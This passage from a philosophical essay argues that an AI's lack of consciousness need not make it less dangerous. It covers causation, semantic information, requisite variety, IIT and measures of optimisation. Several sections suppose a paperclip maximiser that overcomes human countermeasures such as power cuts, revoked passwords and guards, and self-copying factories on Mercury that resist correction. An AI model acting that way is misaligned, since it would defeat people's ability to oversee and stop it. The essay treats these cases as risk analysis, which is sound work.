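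The philosopher Fred Dretske replied by pointing to an earlier kind of cause. He distinguished an event's triggering cause, which makes it happen now, from its structuring cause, which set things up so that the trigger would have that effect. When a visitor presses a doorbell, the press triggers the ring. The structuring cause is the wiring an electrician did years ago, which is why pressing the button rings a bell instead of opening the garage.

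In the robot, the voltages in the column register trigger the command "right". The structuring cause is whatever connected those voltages to that command. The engineer made the connection because those voltages occur when the robot is to the left of the mark. If they had tracked the battery's charge instead, she would have wired them to something else. What the register indicates therefore helps explain why the robot is wired this way, although it does not move any electrons when the circuit runs.

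Dretske thought that content explains a system's own behaviour only if the system learned the connection for itself. The explanation of the hand-wired robot's behaviour depends on what its engineer knew. A robot that learned by trial and error would come closer to his standard. Moves to the right succeeded when the register held those voltages, because the robot really was to the left of the mark, so the learning rule strengthened the link between the voltages and the move. This process needs only a reliable correlation between the register and the robot's position, and a rule that keeps what works, so nobody has to interpret the voltages at any step.

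Neuroscientists make a similar distinction. The Transmitter's *Beyond Newtonian causation in neuroscience* describes an idea from the Dartmouth neuroscientist Peter Ulric Tse called "criterial causation". It stresses the conditions under which a spike affects the next neuron, such as that neuron's threshold and the strengths of its connections. A spike that sets off a movement in one arrangement would do nothing in another.

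Lerchner could accept all this, since an engineer's work and a learning rule are physical processes too. He grants that a robot with sensors and motors solves part of the problem of how symbols get their meaning, because its internal symbols track data from the outside world. He denies that this gives the robot experienced meaning, but the robot needs only the tracking to steer.

### Scrambling the link with the world

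Geiger and colleagues observe that we often want to say an internal state represents something when it has an appropriate place in the system. A physical test can show whether that state's link with the world matters to what the system achieves. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, start from the fact that most correlations are useless, such as the one between a rock's temperature and the weather, which does nothing for the rock. They count as semantic information only the information about its surroundings that a system needs to keep existing.

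To find where a system's power comes from, researchers compare it with a copy whose correlation with its surroundings has been scrambled while everything else stays the same. How much worse the copy does at surviving shows how much the correlation contributed. Rocks swapped between fields crumble no faster over the following year. A hurricane moved to another stretch of warm ocean under cool air is in much the same state an hour later as it would have been otherwise. But a bird that has hidden food for the winter and is then moved to a different forest can't find its stores and is more likely to die. A hurricane has far more energy than a bird, but its correlation with its surroundings contributes almost nothing to its survival.

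Scrambling only some of the correlations between an agent and its world shows which ones help it survive. In Kolchinsky and Wolpert's simulation, food lies at one of five places in a row, and an agent in the middle knows which. That knowledge amounts to log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. The agent can eat anything within one place of where it stands, so it doesn't need to distinguish the three middle places from one another, and scrambling those distinctions doesn't affect its survival. It needs only the remaining 1.37 bits, which distinguish the far left, the middle three places and the far right.

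The same method works on the grid robot if we measure how often it stands on the marked square instead of whether it survives. We leave its battery, motors and program alone, but at every step load its registers with a square drawn at random from the hundred. The program now sends it right in 70% of steps, because seven of the ten columns lie to the left of the mark, and left in 20%. The robot drifts into the corner at column 10, row 1, and spends about half its time there. In the long run it stands on the marked square in 0.34% of steps, less than the 1% it would get by visiting all squares equally. The intact robot stays on the marked square once it arrives. Both robots have the same energy and instructions, so the difference comes entirely from the correlation between the intact robot's registers and its position.

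Only a small part of that correlation matters for any one move. The two registers that locate the robot among a hundred squares carry 6.64 bits, but the program uses them to choose among five commands, which takes about 1.27 bits when the robot is on a random square. If we replaced every column below 8 with a random column below 8, the robot would take the same route, just as the pigeon would still peck if we changed the shade of red.

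Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2023) tried the test on a more lifelike case in *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents*. Their simulated forager burns fuel at a fixed rate and travels in a straight line until it senses food, then turns towards it. They added errors to its heading at 200 levels of noise, with 10,000 runs at each level. Up to a critical level, the noise made little or no difference to how long the forager lived. Above that level, its expected lifetime fell sharply. The forager collects any food that comes close enough, so it can still reach food when its heading is slightly wrong. If it can sense food ten metres away and collect it from one metre, an error of up to about six degrees does no harm.

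The scrambling test can mislead an assessor in several ways. A system with two sources of the same information may lose nothing when the assessor scrambles one of them. For example, a robot that tracks its position with both a camera and a wheel counter would carry on without the camera, and the assessor might conclude that it was not using information at all. The timescale also matters, since scrambling the location of a bird's food will look harmless over five minutes in autumn. Someone must also choose what counts as a loss. Kolchinsky and Wolpert mostly measure how well a system keeps itself within a narrow range of states, and they acknowledge that this is the scientist's choice. That measure would be wrong for a paperclip maximiser that would melt itself down for wire. For that machine, the assessor should scramble its records of where the ore is and measure the change in how many paperclips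 it makes.

### Feedback and requisite variety

A correlation weakens over time unless something renews it. Kolchinsky and Wolpert distinguish information a system has stored at the start, like the bird's memory, from information it picks up as it goes, like the signals a bacterium follows toward food. The second kind makes feedback possible, because the system can act, register what happened, and base its next action on that.

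Suppose the robot's wheels slip on one move in ten, so that it stays where it is. A robot that sets out from the farthest corner with a stored list of 14 moves reaches the mark only if no move fails, which happens in 23% of attempts. A robot that checks its position after every move always gets there, in 15.6 moves on average. Both start with equally good information about the route, but feedback lets the second robot correct for slips that nobody could have predicted.

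W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and one of the founders of cybernetics, worked out how much a controller must be able to do. His law of requisite variety concerns a contest between disturbances and a regulator that responds to them. Let *D* be the number of different disturbances and *R* the number of different responses. If no single response turns two different disturbances into the same outcome, then

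number of outcomes ≥ *D* / *R*.

Ashby argued that a regulator needs as much variety in its responses as there is in the disturbances it must counteract, so producing one outcome from a hundred disturbances takes at least a hundred responses.

The robot starts on any of the hundred squares painted on an open floor and has to get to the mark. If it senses both its column and its row, it can choose a different journey for each square and always end up in the same place. If its row sensor breaks, it can distinguish only ten cases, so it has ten journeys to choose from. With a hundred starting squares and ten journeys, the law gives at least ten possible endings, and here there are exactly ten. The robot always reaches column 8, but it ends in the row where it started or a fixed number of rows away.

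The result changes when the walls are put back. A robot with no row sensor can drive nine squares towards row 1, so that the wall stops it there whatever row it began in, and then come back two squares to row 3. It reaches the right row every time without sensing where it started. This does not break the law, whose condition excludes cases like this one, where one response brings many disturbances to the same outcome. Before crediting a machine with its success, an assessor should check whether such walls are doing the regulating, since a system that relies on them will fail where they are missing.

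When a machine's opponents are people, the disturbances it must handle are their countermeasures. If a company can cut the machine's power, revoke its passwords or put armed guards on its factory, and each requires a different answer, a machine with only one response will lose to anyone who tries a countermeasure it can't answer. The law sets only a minimum, because it concerns the number of responses and not their quality. But it does rule out a blind process that overcomes intelligent opponents by repeating itself, unless the process is large or fast enough to absorb everything they do.

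### The program selects and the star pays

A program has hardly any energy of its own. The signal for "right" may carry a few thousandths of a watt, while the motor it switches draws several watts from the battery. Engineers use the term amplification when a small input controls a much larger supply of energy in this way.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert describe an extreme case. A hamburger holding a million joules of usable energy is in one of two places, and an agent has time to visit only one. Learning which place takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules or so at room temperature, the physical minimum for one bit. Without that bit, the agent goes to the wrong place half the time and loses 500,000 joules on average, so the bit gains it about 10²⁶ times the minimum energy needed to acquire it. Real sensors use far more than the minimum, but even a very wasteful one could use much less energy than the agent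 gains. All of the gain comes from energy already in the hamburger, which the bit allows the agent to find reliably.

The same division of labour holds on the scale of a star system. The Sun emits about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. Pulling the Earth completely apart against its own gravity would take about 2.3 × 10³² joules, which the Sun emits in about a week. The Sun therefore already supplies enough energy to dismantle planets, and nearly all of it goes off into space.

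A machine would first have to capture that energy, and the usual proposal is that it would do so by copying itself. Suppose a one-tonne factory can build another one-tonne factory out of rock and sunlight. Mercury has a mass of 3.3 × 10²⁰ tonnes, which is about 2⁶⁸, so 68 doublings would turn the whole planet into factories. At one doubling a year, that would take 68 years. The size of the first factory makes little difference, since starting with a thousand tonnes would save only ten doublings. The instructions for building a factory would not need to get longer as the number of factories grew.

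Copying alone is not enough, because the factories would run short of power. Taking Mercury apart requires about 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules. The planet receives 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, so the work would take more than 300,000 years even if no energy were wasted. The collectors therefore have to leave the planet and spread out around the Sun.

Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg modelled this in *Eternity in Six Hours* (2013), a paper about how a civilisation might spread between galaxies. Machines on Mercury launch material into orbit, turn it into solar collectors, and use the extra power to launch more. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that

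- the collectors capture a third of the sunlight that reaches them,
- a tenth of the captured energy goes into lifting material off the planet,
- half of Mercury's material is suitable for collectors,
- five years pass between digging material up and having a working collector in orbit.

They calculate that Mercury would be gone in 31 years, most of it in the last four.

A rough calculation shows why it could go so fast. One square kilometre of collectors at Mercury's distance from the Sun receives about 9 billion watts, and a thirtieth of that, 300 million watts, is left for lifting material. Each kilogram needs 9 million joules to escape, so the square kilometre lifts about 33 kilograms a second, or 5.3 million tonnes in five years. If the collectors weigh 3.9 kilograms per square metre, the weight at which half of Mercury would be just enough to enclose the Sun, the usable half of those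 5.3 million tonnes makes about 670 square kilometres of new collectors. With the five-year delay, the area doubles about every eight months and grows from one square kilometre to a complete sphere in about 39 years. Thinner collectors would bring this closer to 31 years.

The estimate depends surprisingly little on efficiency. If the collectors worked only a tenth as well, growth would take about 60% longer. Doubling the delay from five years to ten would slow it by about 80%. The stronger objections therefore concern the delay and whether the loop would close at all. Nobody has built a factory that makes all its own parts, including its computer chips, from raw rock. If even one component in a thousand has to come from Earth, growth stops when Earth's supply runs out.

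Heat is another obstacle. If lifting takes a tenth of the energy, the other nine-tenths, about 1.6 × 10³¹ joules, goes into digging, refining and losses, most of it during the last four years. If just one per cent of this ended up as heat on Mercury's surface, the surface would have to reach about 4,000 kelvin to radiate it away, which is above iron's boiling point of around 3,100. Machines that had to keep the ground at 1,000 kelvin would need some 1,200 years unless they built radiators much larger than the planet. Refining the material in orbit would help, but the material would still have to be lifted off the ground. The figure of 31 years looks to me like a lower limit set by energy supply, and a realistic figure could be many times larger.

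Even 1,200 years is short for a star system, and no figure in the calculation depends on whether the machines feel anything. They need a program that keeps using captured energy to capture more, in a place where the energy and material are already available. Whether a system would seek so much matter depends on its goal.

### Microbes that changed the air

Cyanobacteria transformed the Earth without any foresight. These microbes live on sunlight, split water and release oxygen as a waste product. About 2.4 billion years ago, oxygen began to build up in an atmosphere that had contained almost none, and today it makes up 21% of the air. Each microbe is far too small to see, but they drew power from the Sun and multiplied by copying themselves, the same two sources that the Mercury model relies on.

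The case lacks the main feature of steering, though, because nothing in the microbes tracked the amount of oxygen in the air and acted to raise it. They did respond to their surroundings, but if we could have scrambled any correlation between their internal states and that amount, they would have gone on releasing oxygen as before. For a very long time, dissolved iron and volcanic gases used up most of the oxygen they made, and the microbes did not look for a way round this. Oxygen accumulated once production outran the processes that removed it. If the chemistry of the rocks had been different, this might have taken much longer, or the oxygen might have stopped at another level. A paperclip maximiser whose paperclips were being destroyed by a chemical reaction would find the cause and stop it, or move its factories elsewhere.

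## Testing the claim that only experience has causal power of its own

Voltages, correlations with the surroundings and captured energy explain how the grid robot reaches its mark and how factories could multiply on Mercury, without any reference to experience. Some theories of consciousness nevertheless hold that only things with experience have real causal power, while others hold that experience has no power at all. The test for each theory is whether it predicts that a system without experience would behave differently from one with it, or only describes the same behaviour in different words. A lack of experience could make a machine less dangerous only if it changed how the machine behaves.

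### How integrated information theory measures a whole

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed integrated information theory (IIT) in 2004. In *Only what exists can cause* (2022), Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues conclude from IIT that only conscious beings exist in the full sense, and only they can properly cause anything.

The theory starts from experience and works towards physics. In *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory*, Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2025) list five properties that they think every experience has. An experience exists for whoever has it, is specific, forms one whole, has definite borders and has a structure. A conscious system must have causal power over itself, and that power must have the same five properties. The integration must be physical and not merely functional, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated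 Information Theory of Consciousness* explains, so running a program whose steps depend on one another is not enough.

To measure integration, researchers record how each part of a system responds to every possible state of the other parts. They then cut the system in two, replace the signals across the cut with noise, and calculate how much less the system's present state determines about its past and future. The score, φ (phi), is the loss from the cut that makes the least difference, because a system that can be divided at even one place with little loss is not very integrated.

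Suppose two switches each copy the other's last position, so that their present positions determine their next ones. If someone cuts the wire from switch A to switch B and feeds B coin tosses instead, B's next position becomes random, and the pair loses one bit of information. Cutting the other wire also loses one bit, so on a simplified count the pair scores one bit. If we add a lamp that copies switch A and affects nothing, the trio scores zero, because blocking the lamp's influence on the switches changes nothing. Adding a thousand more such lamps would leave the whole system at zero, but the two switches on their own would still score one bit.

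Tononi calls a set of parts a complex if its φ is higher than that of every set that overlaps it. A second quantity, capital Φ, is the sum of what all the groups of parts within the complex contribute, plus the overlaps between their contributions. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2022) takes Φ as the amount of consciousness and the pattern of contributions as its quality. Researchers use an algorithm to calculate these quantities, but according to *Integrated information theory* (2026) this doesn't make consciousness itself an algorithm.

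The grid robot's controller has a φ of zero because its sensors set its registers and its registers set the motor command, with no wire leading back. Suppose a second robot has no position sensors and tracks its position by counting its own moves. Its registers set the command and the command updates the registers, a loop of the kind that can raise φ above zero. From column 1, row 10, both robots take the same 14 moves to the mark. But if someone lifts the second robot from column 4, row 10 to column 5, row 6, its registers don't change. It drives four squares right, tries to drive seven towards row 1, hits the wall and stops at column 9, row 1. Moved the same way, the robot with sensors still reaches the mark. The second robot failed because its registers no longer correlated with its position, not because it had a loop, and φ doesn't measure that correlation.

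### Four gates and a computer that copies them

*Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) compares simple systems with a basic computer that simulates them. In one case, for which Tononi and colleagues give the figures, the target system consists of four logic gates that form a single complex with φ above zero. The computer has 117 gates and does everything the target does, but as a whole it has φ = 0. Some of its parts, such as the memory registers and the clock, have φ above zero, but their structure stays the same whichever system the computer simulates.

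Four gates, each on or off, have only 16 joint states. If they take no input, a table with 16 rows of four bits gives the next state for each current one, so a small computer can simulate them. The 117 gates have about 1.7 × 10³⁵ states, far too many for anyone to work through. But a single harmless cut is enough to show that the whole scores zero, and a clock that drives the other parts and receives nothing from them would provide one.

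Findlay and colleagues conclude that the result doesn't depend on what the target system does. If the theory is right, a digital computer could simulate a person's behaviour, perhaps by simulating every neuron, without having the person's experience. The case applies the theory rather than testing it, because it assumes that φ tracks experience. Anyone could check the match in behaviour without that assumption by running the two systems side by side.

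Tononi and Boly (2025), who support the theory, write in *Integrated Information Theory* that computers may soon do everything people do without experiencing anything, which they call "doing without being". Marshall and colleagues hold that the functions a computer performs do not make it conscious, but leave open whether its physical structure could. The proof about the 117 gates does not cover quantum computers or chips built to work like networks of neurons. If IIT is true, the same paperclip program might run with experience on one kind of chip and without it on another, and make the same number of paperclips on both.

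An earlier paper on the theory, *Consciousness* (2014), compares simulating consciousness to simulating a giant star, which doesn't bend the space-time around the computer. The comparison may hold for experience, but it fails for control, because a simulated chess player produces real moves, and a simulated engineer connected to a factory would give it real instructions.

### Two meanings of "cause"

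The same people hold that a computer may do everything we do and that it cannot cause anything. Their argument for holding both views is roughly as follows.

1. To exist physically is to be able to take and make a difference, which we find out by manipulating things and observing what follows.
2. To exist in the full sense, a thing must make that difference to itself, as one whole.
3. Only what exists in the full sense can properly cause.
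4. A computer is not a whole of this kind, so it cannot properly cause.

In the first step, a transistor, a rock or a register can "make a difference", but by the third, causing something requires a conscious subject at the origin. Tononi and colleagues mark this change in meaning by calling causes within such subjects intrinsic and all others extrinsic, and they don't object to people saying that a rock caused a crash. The table applies both senses to three of their examples and to the robot.

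| Event | Did it change what happened? | Is it an intrinsic cause? |
|---|---|---|
| A rock rolls downhill into an empty car | Yes | No |
| A burst of activity in the spinal cord raises a sleeper's hand | Yes | No |
| A person decides to raise a hand | Yes | Yes |
| A register reading below 8 sends the robot right | Yes | No |

The owner of the car has the same repair bill whichever words we use. Even if a paperclip maximiser running on ordinary chips took the planets apart, it would cause nothing in the intrinsic sense. Tononi and colleagues also infer that computers are not responsible for anything. Like Véliz's argument about moral agency, this inference concerns blame rather than damage.

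When told that a machine has no causal power of its own, an assessor can ask what a conscious system with the same inputs and equipment would do that the machine would not. If the answer doesn't include any ability the machine lacks, the assessment of danger should not change.

### Can anyone show that IIT is wrong?

In 2023 more than a hundred researchers signed an open letter calling IIT pseudoscience. Adrien Doerig and colleagues had made a precise version of that charge in 2019, which they called the unfolding argument. For any limited stretch of time, an engineer can replace a network that contains loops with a loop-free one that gives the same outputs for the same inputs. Each time step gets its own layer of copies of the network's units, so signals only run forward. The replacement scores zero on IIT's measure of consciousness, but if the original reports seeing red, so does the replacement.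 Experimenters who trust such reports must conclude that IIT is false, because it implies that the replacement has no experience, and those who don't trust them have no way to test the theory.

Other theories may share this difficulty with IIT. Hoel (2025), in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, argues that many theories of consciousness, including some based on what a system does, are either unfalsifiable or trivial.

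Defenders answer that a theory of consciousness should be tested on healthy adult humans, since nobody seriously doubts that they are conscious. Marshall and colleagues propose confirming the theory in humans and then extending it to machines, with as much confidence as the human evidence supports. Albantakis (2025), in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, gives the cerebellum as an example of what the theory explains. It has more neurons than the cortex but contributes nothing to experience, which fits its modular and mostly one-way wiring. The theory also implies that neurons that could have fired but stayed silent may contribute to experience, and researchers are now testing this. Such tests are hard to design because a person whose brain activity is the same will give the same report.

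This is a reasonable answer to the charge that nothing could count against the theory, but the evidence still falls far short of establishing the claim about computers. The full calculation is feasible only for very small networks, typically three to six units in published examples. Albantakis reports that other researchers therefore distinguish a "weak" IIT, which looks for signs of integration in the brain, from a "strong" IIT, which identifies experience with a causal structure. The claim about computers comes from strong IIT, but most experiments bear on the weak version.

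The Cogitate Consortium published a test of IIT in *Nature* in 2025. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which supporters of IIT and of global neuronal workspace theory agreed on their predictions beforehand. Workspace theory holds that we become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, with frontal areas playing a central part. The researchers recorded the brain activity of 256 people while showing them faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for between half a second and a second and a half. Responses in some areas at the back of the brain lasted as long as the picture did, as supporters of IIT had predicted. But the researchers did not find the lasting synchronisation within the back of the cortex that IIT's supporters had also predicted, which challenges the idea that connections there specify what a person experiences. Workspace theory did no better, since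 the burst of activity its supporters predicted when the picture disappeared was mostly missing.

Nobody calculated Φ for a brain in that study, and none of its results concerned what a system without experience can do. Tononi and colleagues suggest experiments that would test causes more directly, in which a person's hand moves because of a tap on a tendon, a magnetic pulse to the brain, a passing urge, or a considered decision about which charity to support. They predict that only the urge and the decision will trace back to the brain's main complex, and that the decision will do so more strongly. Success would be impressive, but the hand would also move in the two conditions that don't trace back to the main complex.

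According to the unfolding argument, a system with low φ can behave in the same way as one with high φ. Experimenters therefore can't test IIT by observing behaviour, and IIT gives no reason to think that a machine would be less dangerous because it lacked consciousness.

### What matter is in itself

Bertrand Russell argued in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that physics describes the structure of the world but not its inner nature. Physics describes an electron's charge, for example, as a tendency to repel other electrons and attract protons. Russellian monists suggest that experience, or something from which experience arises, is what has these tendencies, which would give experience causal power.

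The philosopher David Pearce defends a strong version of this claim, which he calls non-materialist physicalism. He accepts the equations of physics as a complete description of how the world behaves and holds that the fields they describe consist of experience. In his view, most matter has only disconnected specks of experience. He thinks a waking brain has a unified experience because quantum effects bind these specks together for extremely short periods, and that ordinary digital computers lack this unity.

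If the general view is true, a paperclip maximiser's electrons have the same inner nature as a person's, so experience is also the only thing with causal power in the machine's circuits. The machine would be non-conscious only in the sense that no experience belonged to it as a whole. It would still behave as the equations of physics describe, just as it would if matter had no inner nature.

Pearce does make two claims that go beyond redescription. One is that sensitive enough instruments should detect the quantum effects in the brain. This is a hard test, because the physicist Max Tegmark calculated in 1999 that these effects would vanish within about 10⁻¹³ seconds or less, at least ten billion times faster than neurons operate. The other is that minds without binding have limited abilities, which assessors can check ability by ability.

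algekalipso's argument from frame invariance also makes experience the basic reality. The term comes from relativity. A spaceship that is 100 metres long to its crew measures 80 metres to someone it passes at 60 per cent of the speed of light, so its length depends on the frame of reference. But everybody agrees on how many times the clock on board ticks between two events on the ship. algekalipso takes this kind of agreement as the mark of the real, and denies that algorithms have it.

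By the same standard, a machine's effects are real. Observers in every frame agree on whether the robot ended up on the painted square, even if they number the columns differently. Under relativity, they also agree on the order of two events if one can influence the other. They therefore agree that the column register was forced to 9 before the robot turned left, and that an order to dismantle a planet came before the planet's destruction.

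Another objection in the same comment shows what algekalipso means by causal power. He writes that the feeling of urgency behind our efforts to reduce suffering has a shape with "intrinsic causal effects", but adds that these effects show up as such only in other experiences. An effect on experiences differs from an effect on iron ore, so a machine could lack the power he describes and still collect all the ore.

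### Huxley's whistle and Chalmers's zombies

Epiphenomenalists hold that physical processes produce experience but that experience has no effects. The biologist Thomas Henry Huxley argued for this in an 1874 lecture, *On the Hypothesis that Animals Are Automata, and Its History*. He described a frog without the front part of its brain, sitting on a person's hand. As the hand slowly tilts, the frog climbs with apparent care until it balances on the edge. Huxley thought the frog was probably not conscious, which suggested that delicate, well-timed movement doesn't require consciousness. He compared consciousness to the steam whistle of a locomotive, which accompanies the engine's work without influencing its machinery.

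A real steam whistle affects the engine slightly, because it uses steam. Under strict epiphenomenalism, experience would be like a whistle that used no steam, so two systems with the same physical workings would behave the same way even if only one had experience.

William James argued that feelings affect what animals do, because pleasure and pain match what helps and harms them so well. Natural selection could hardly have made burns hurt and food taste good if feelings never affected behaviour. This is a serious argument that experience influences what animals do, but it doesn't show that only experience could have that influence. A fuse, for example, protects a wire from burning, and nobody thinks that either of them feels pain.

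The best-known version of the zombie argument comes from Chalmers's book *The Conscious Mind* (1996). He asks us to imagine a zombie that matches a person down to the last particle. If we can imagine it without contradiction, he argues, it is possible. The physical facts then don't guarantee the facts about experience, and physicalism is false. Critics deny that we can really imagine such a being, or that what we can imagine must be possible. Chalmers himself doesn't think the actual laws of nature allow zombies.

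Zombies don't prove that a non-conscious AI could match people. The zombie behaves like a person because Chalmers stipulates that it is physically identical to one and assumes that physics is enough to produce behaviour. A computer is not a physical copy of anybody. Whether it can match a person depends on what its own workings can do, and we can't learn that by imagining a zombie.

### If experience does push matter around

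Interactionist dualists instead hold that experience changes the course of physical events. If they are right, removing experience from a brain would change what the person did, and neuroscientists should find neurons that fire when their physical inputs don't account for it. No such finding has won general acceptance.

Johannes Kleiner and Tim Ludwig set out a separate difficulty about computer chips in 2023. Manufacturers design and test processors to follow a specification, and they suppress or correct deviations from it. If experience made a processor depart from what its circuits should do, engineers would treat the departure as a fault. Kleiner and Ludwig conclude that if experience makes a difference to how a system's states unfold, AI systems on such chips cannot be conscious. The argument doesn't apply if experience simply is the ordinary physics of the chip, as a Russellian monist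 might say, but in that case experience doesn't change any prediction about what the chip will do.

Correctly working digital machines have done everything they have done so far through their specified physics, with no additional influence from experience. An interactionist can still argue that such machines will never acquire a particular ability, but would have to explain why circuits that follow their specification could not produce it.

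## Measuring how far a system steers its surroundings

A machine can control its position on a board and have no influence on anything else. An assessor can judge how much a system controls by checking how narrow a range of outcomes it reaches, whether it still reaches them after disturbances, and how well a supposed goal predicts its individual choices.

### Bits against a baseline

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a measure of how small a target a system hits. As Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, describes it, we rank every possible outcome by the system's goal and count the outcomes at least as good as the one it reached. Then

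optimisation power = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good / all possible outcomes).

When the grid robot stands on the marked square, only one square in a hundred is that good, so it scores log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. If nearer squares count as better and the robot stops one square short, five squares are at least as good, so it scores log₂ (100/5), or about 4.3 bits.

These figures assume that without steering the robot would be equally likely to end up on any square. The same arrival gets a different score with a different baseline, so a score in bits means little unless the baseline is stated with it. If the robot starts in the farthest corner and the baseline is 14 random moves, it would reach the mark about once in 78,000 attempts, so its arrival is worth 16.3 bits. If the baseline is a robot with a flat battery, which would never leave the corner, the score is infinite. *Towards Measures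 of Optimisation* (2023), which compares several such measures, makes the baseline explicit as a default distribution, meaning what we would expect if the system did nothing or took some default action. The score also depends on the size of the space. With every square equally likely, the robot would score 19.9 bits on a board of 1,000 by 1,000 squares using the same simple rule.

The measure also needs a goal, and anyone who chooses the goal after seeing the outcome can make any process look powerful. Thirty coin tosses produce one of about a billion sequences. Whichever one comes up, the coin scores 30 bits if we suppose that sequence was its goal. Yudkowsky's remedy is to accept a supposed goal only if it shortens our description of later events by more bits than it takes to state. Naming one square in a hundred takes 6.6 bits, and the robot's first arrival there saves only that much.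 After ten arrivals from random starting squares, the net saving is about 60 bits. The popcorn key never produced a net saving, because every new run required adding to the key.

A guess about a system's goal can explain more bits than it takes to state and still add nothing. A coin with two heads scores 30 bits in 30 tosses, but we can explain that without saying it wants to land heads. Yudkowsky thinks talk of goals becomes useful when we can disturb a system so much that we can't predict its next steps, but can still predict where it will end up.

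Readers of the essay raised further problems. One pointed out that the measure ignores the number of attempts. A robot that moves at random and stops when it crosses the mark also scores 6.6 bits, although it needs about 227 moves on average instead of 6.2. Another objected that wealth and power also let people achieve unlikely things. Yudkowsky answered that he did not equate intelligence with bits in any one domain. The objection matters less to someone judging danger, since a machine that pays people to achieve its goals still achieves them. A third reader noted that a modest score can be evidence against steering. If any capable system would have reached 100 bits, a score of only 10 suggests that no such system was at work, even though a result that good would occur by chance only once in 1,024 attempts.

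### Bowls, thermostats and trees

A single outcome, however unlikely, may be luck, so *The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) looks at what happens when someone interferes. It defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from a wide range of starting states to a much smaller set of target states, despite disturbances along the way. The system includes everything involved, so the ball and the bowl form one system, as do the robot and its board.

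| System | Starts from | Ends at | Recovers from | Does not recover from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a bowl | Any point inside the bowl | The bottom | A push | A barrier, or a push over the rim |
| Room with a thermostat and heater | Any temperature below 20 °C | About 20 °C | An open window | A heatwave, or a blown fuse |
| Tree in good soil | A seed, or a tree of any size | A full-grown tree | A lost branch | Poisoned soil |
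| Grid robot on its board | Any of the hundred squares | The marked square | Someone moving it | A cut wire, or a wall round the mark |

Moving billiard balls always come to rest, but they don't meet Flint's definition of optimisation because nudging one along the way changes where they stop. A bottle cap keeps water in a small region, and Daniel Filan had used it as an awkward case for definitions of optimisation. Flint answers that it doesn't qualify either, because the water starts in the region where it ends, and nothing brings back a drop that gets out.

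Flint puts a ball in the same class as a robot and treats the difference between them as one of degree. If we divide the floor of the bowl into a hundred equal patches, the ball and the robot both narrow a hundred possible places to one, so both score 6.6 bits. But a ball stops at the first barrier, whereas a clever enough robot with the job of getting the ball to the bottom would lift it over. An assessor who counts only bits would miss this difference, which matters most when people put up the barriers.

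Flint also considers how small a change would give a system a different target. The thermostat needs only a turn of the dial, and the robot needs changes to two stored numbers. Changing where the ball ends up requires a new bowl, and giving the tree differently shaped leaves would mean changing the DNA in all its cells at once. The features that make the robot easy to redirect also make it fragile, because one wrong bit in its memory can disable it, while a tree can grow back from a stump. Self-copying factories on Mercury would be an unwelcome combination of the robot's flexibility and the tree's resilience. Each factory could be as flexible as a robot, but because every one carried its own copy of the program, damaging or correcting a few would affect the whole system as little as pruning affects a tree.

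Flint's account does not specify how much smaller the target range must be than the starting range, so the assessor still has to count states and choose a baseline. The assessor also has to set a time limit, since every thermostat eventually stops working. The most serious difficulty is that assessors can test only the disturbances they think of, and a system that recovers from a hundred random disturbances may still fail against one that an opponent has chosen carefully.

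### A mouse and some cheese

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we are justified in attributing a goal to a system when this helps us predict what it does. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a numerical measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). Its first example is a mouse that sees cheese and goes towards it 80% of the time. The cheese is equally likely to be on the mouse's left or right.

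We suppose that cheese is worth 1 to the mouse and no cheese −1. We then build a model mouse that takes action *a* in situation *s* with probability

*p*β(*a* | *s*) ∝ exp(β × expected utility of *a* in *s*).

At β = 0 the model guesses, and as β grows it picks the better option more and more reliably. For any given level of success, this is the most random model that achieves it, so it adds no other assumption about mice. If there are *k* options at each choice, the score is

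MEG = max over β of the average of Σ [ln *p*β(*a* | *s*) − ln(1/*k*)],

where the sum runs over the system's choices and the average over what the real system does. In a series of choices, the model also takes account of the options that each move leaves open.

The best fit for this mouse is β = ln 2, at which the model goes to the cheese 80% of the time, as the mouse does. The model's predictions have an average log-probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for guessing, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. In bits, the scores are 0.28 and 1.

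Suppose the grid robot's utility is 1 if it stands on the mark 14 moves after leaving the farthest corner, and 0 otherwise. Of the roughly 268 million sequences of 14 moves, 3,432 succeed. Under the best model, each of those 3,432 is equally likely, so the robot scores log₂(268,435,456 / 3,432), or 16.3 bits. This is also its optimisation power against a baseline of random moves.

The two measures differ when a system succeeds by luck. A mouse that guesses finds the cheese half the time and scores one bit each time it does, so its optimisation power averages half a bit. Its MEG is zero, because assuming it wants cheese doesn't help predict where it will go. MEG is also zero for any outcome the system can't influence.

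MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure on a 4-by-10 grid with a cliff along one edge and a wind that sometimes blows the agent towards it. As they made an agent's moves more random, its score fell towards zero. The score for the official goal also fell when they enlarged the goal region from one square to as many as four, because more ways of behaving would succeed by accident.

A high score does not always mean the system seeks the supposed goal. A mouse that always runs away from cheese also scores 0.69, because the cheese's location predicts its moves equally well. The choice of outcome matters even more. Any system that always responds in the same way gets the maximum score for the "goal" of making exactly the moves it makes, so scoring a language model on the text it produces would be uninformative. The score may also be misleadingly low if the assessor leaves out the system's actual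 goal. MacDermott and colleagues therefore describe MEG as the evidence provided by a set of variables, and warn that the score can change when conditions do.

To calculate the measure, an assessor must also be able to test different ways of behaving in the same environment, so records of past behaviour are not enough. The assessor could do this for a simulated factory, but hardly for a star system.

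### Tests on language models

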